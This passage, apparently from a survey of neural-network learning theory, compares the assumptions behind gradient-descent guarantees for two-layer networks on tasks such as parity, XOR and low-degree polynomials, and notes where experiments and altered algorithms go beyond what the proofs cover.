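| Zhou and colleagues, kernel regime | Random, paired so that the output is zero | Large polynomial in n, d and L | All but the output layer | Reused | Squared | Target smooth relative to the kernel |
| Shi and colleagues, gradient features | Random, paired so that the output is zero | Order r⁴/(pε⁴) | Both layers, without biases | Fresh | Hinge or logistic | A few gradient features suffice |
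| Barak and colleagues, sparse parity | +1 or −1 | Order 2ᵏ k log(k/ε) | First layer for one step, then the output layer | Fresh, batches of order dᵏ log d | Hinge | Uniform bits, even k |
| Glasgow, XOR | Small, random | Between a power of log d and a power of d | Both layers, without biases | Fresh, batches of at least about d | Logistic | Uniform bits |
| Xu and colleagues, XOR clusters | Tiny, random | At least order n^0.02 | First layer | Reused, all at once | Logistic | Gaussian clusters with more than n⁵ coordinates |
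| Boursier and Flammarion, noisy linear target | Small, larger output weights | Any | Both layers | Reused, more than order d³ log d | Squared | Symmetric, with a gap at the boundary |
| Barzilai, blocks of conjunctions | Tiny, random | Exponential in about d^(2/9) | First layer for one noisy step, then the output layer | Fresh | Logistic in the first step | Any distribution, known blocks |

No theorem in the table matches ordinary practice in every column. The theorems often assume fresh examples for each batch because the batch is then independent of the current weights, so its average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole distribution. When training reuses examples, the weights already depend on them, and errors in the estimate can build up.

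### Success without a proof

Barak and colleagues also trained networks on a limited set of far fewer than dᵏ examples, with a penalty on large weights. At some training-set sizes, the networks first fitted the training set without predicting new data, then learned the parity much later. Their theorems do not cover this case.

Barak and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks also doesn't cover small batches or ordinary random starting weights, although both worked in the experiments. Extending the proof to random weights would require a general lower bound on the gradient for relevant bits, and such bounds are hard to prove. When they measured the gap between relevant and irrelevant bits during training, it was within a small constant factor of its value when all the weights equal 1. Their explanation may therefore also apply to ordinary training, but the measurement doesn't prove that it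 does.

### Proofs for altered algorithms

Some guarantees concern a procedure designed to make the proof possible. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, 2026) obtains a nearly optimal error of order dᵏ/n for polynomials of degree k on a sphere. The method adds features to a two-layer ReLU network that record which neurons are active at the start of training. These features are needed because the kernel of an ordinary ReLU network without biases misses the odd-degree parts of a polynomial from degree three upwards. The method also restricts the network's output at each step to a limited number of the kernel's directions.

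The method takes its directions from a kernel that the starting weights determine and mainly adapts how many of them to use, though Yang and Li describe this as feature learning. The result requires at least order d²ᵏ examples, or about 6 million for quadratic functions of 50 coordinates if the constant is 1. The result does not show that ordinary gradient descent would achieve the same error.

Barzilai's proof likewise depends on noise injected during a single hidden-layer step. More commonly, theorists train one layer at a time, as in the parity theorem by Barak and colleagues. This can produce a different outcome from training all the layers together. In one experiment by Barak and colleagues, a deep network with polynomial activations learned a parity almost perfectly when all its layers trained together. Training the layers one after another could not do better than guessing, because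 the first layer alone offered no improvement for the next to build on.
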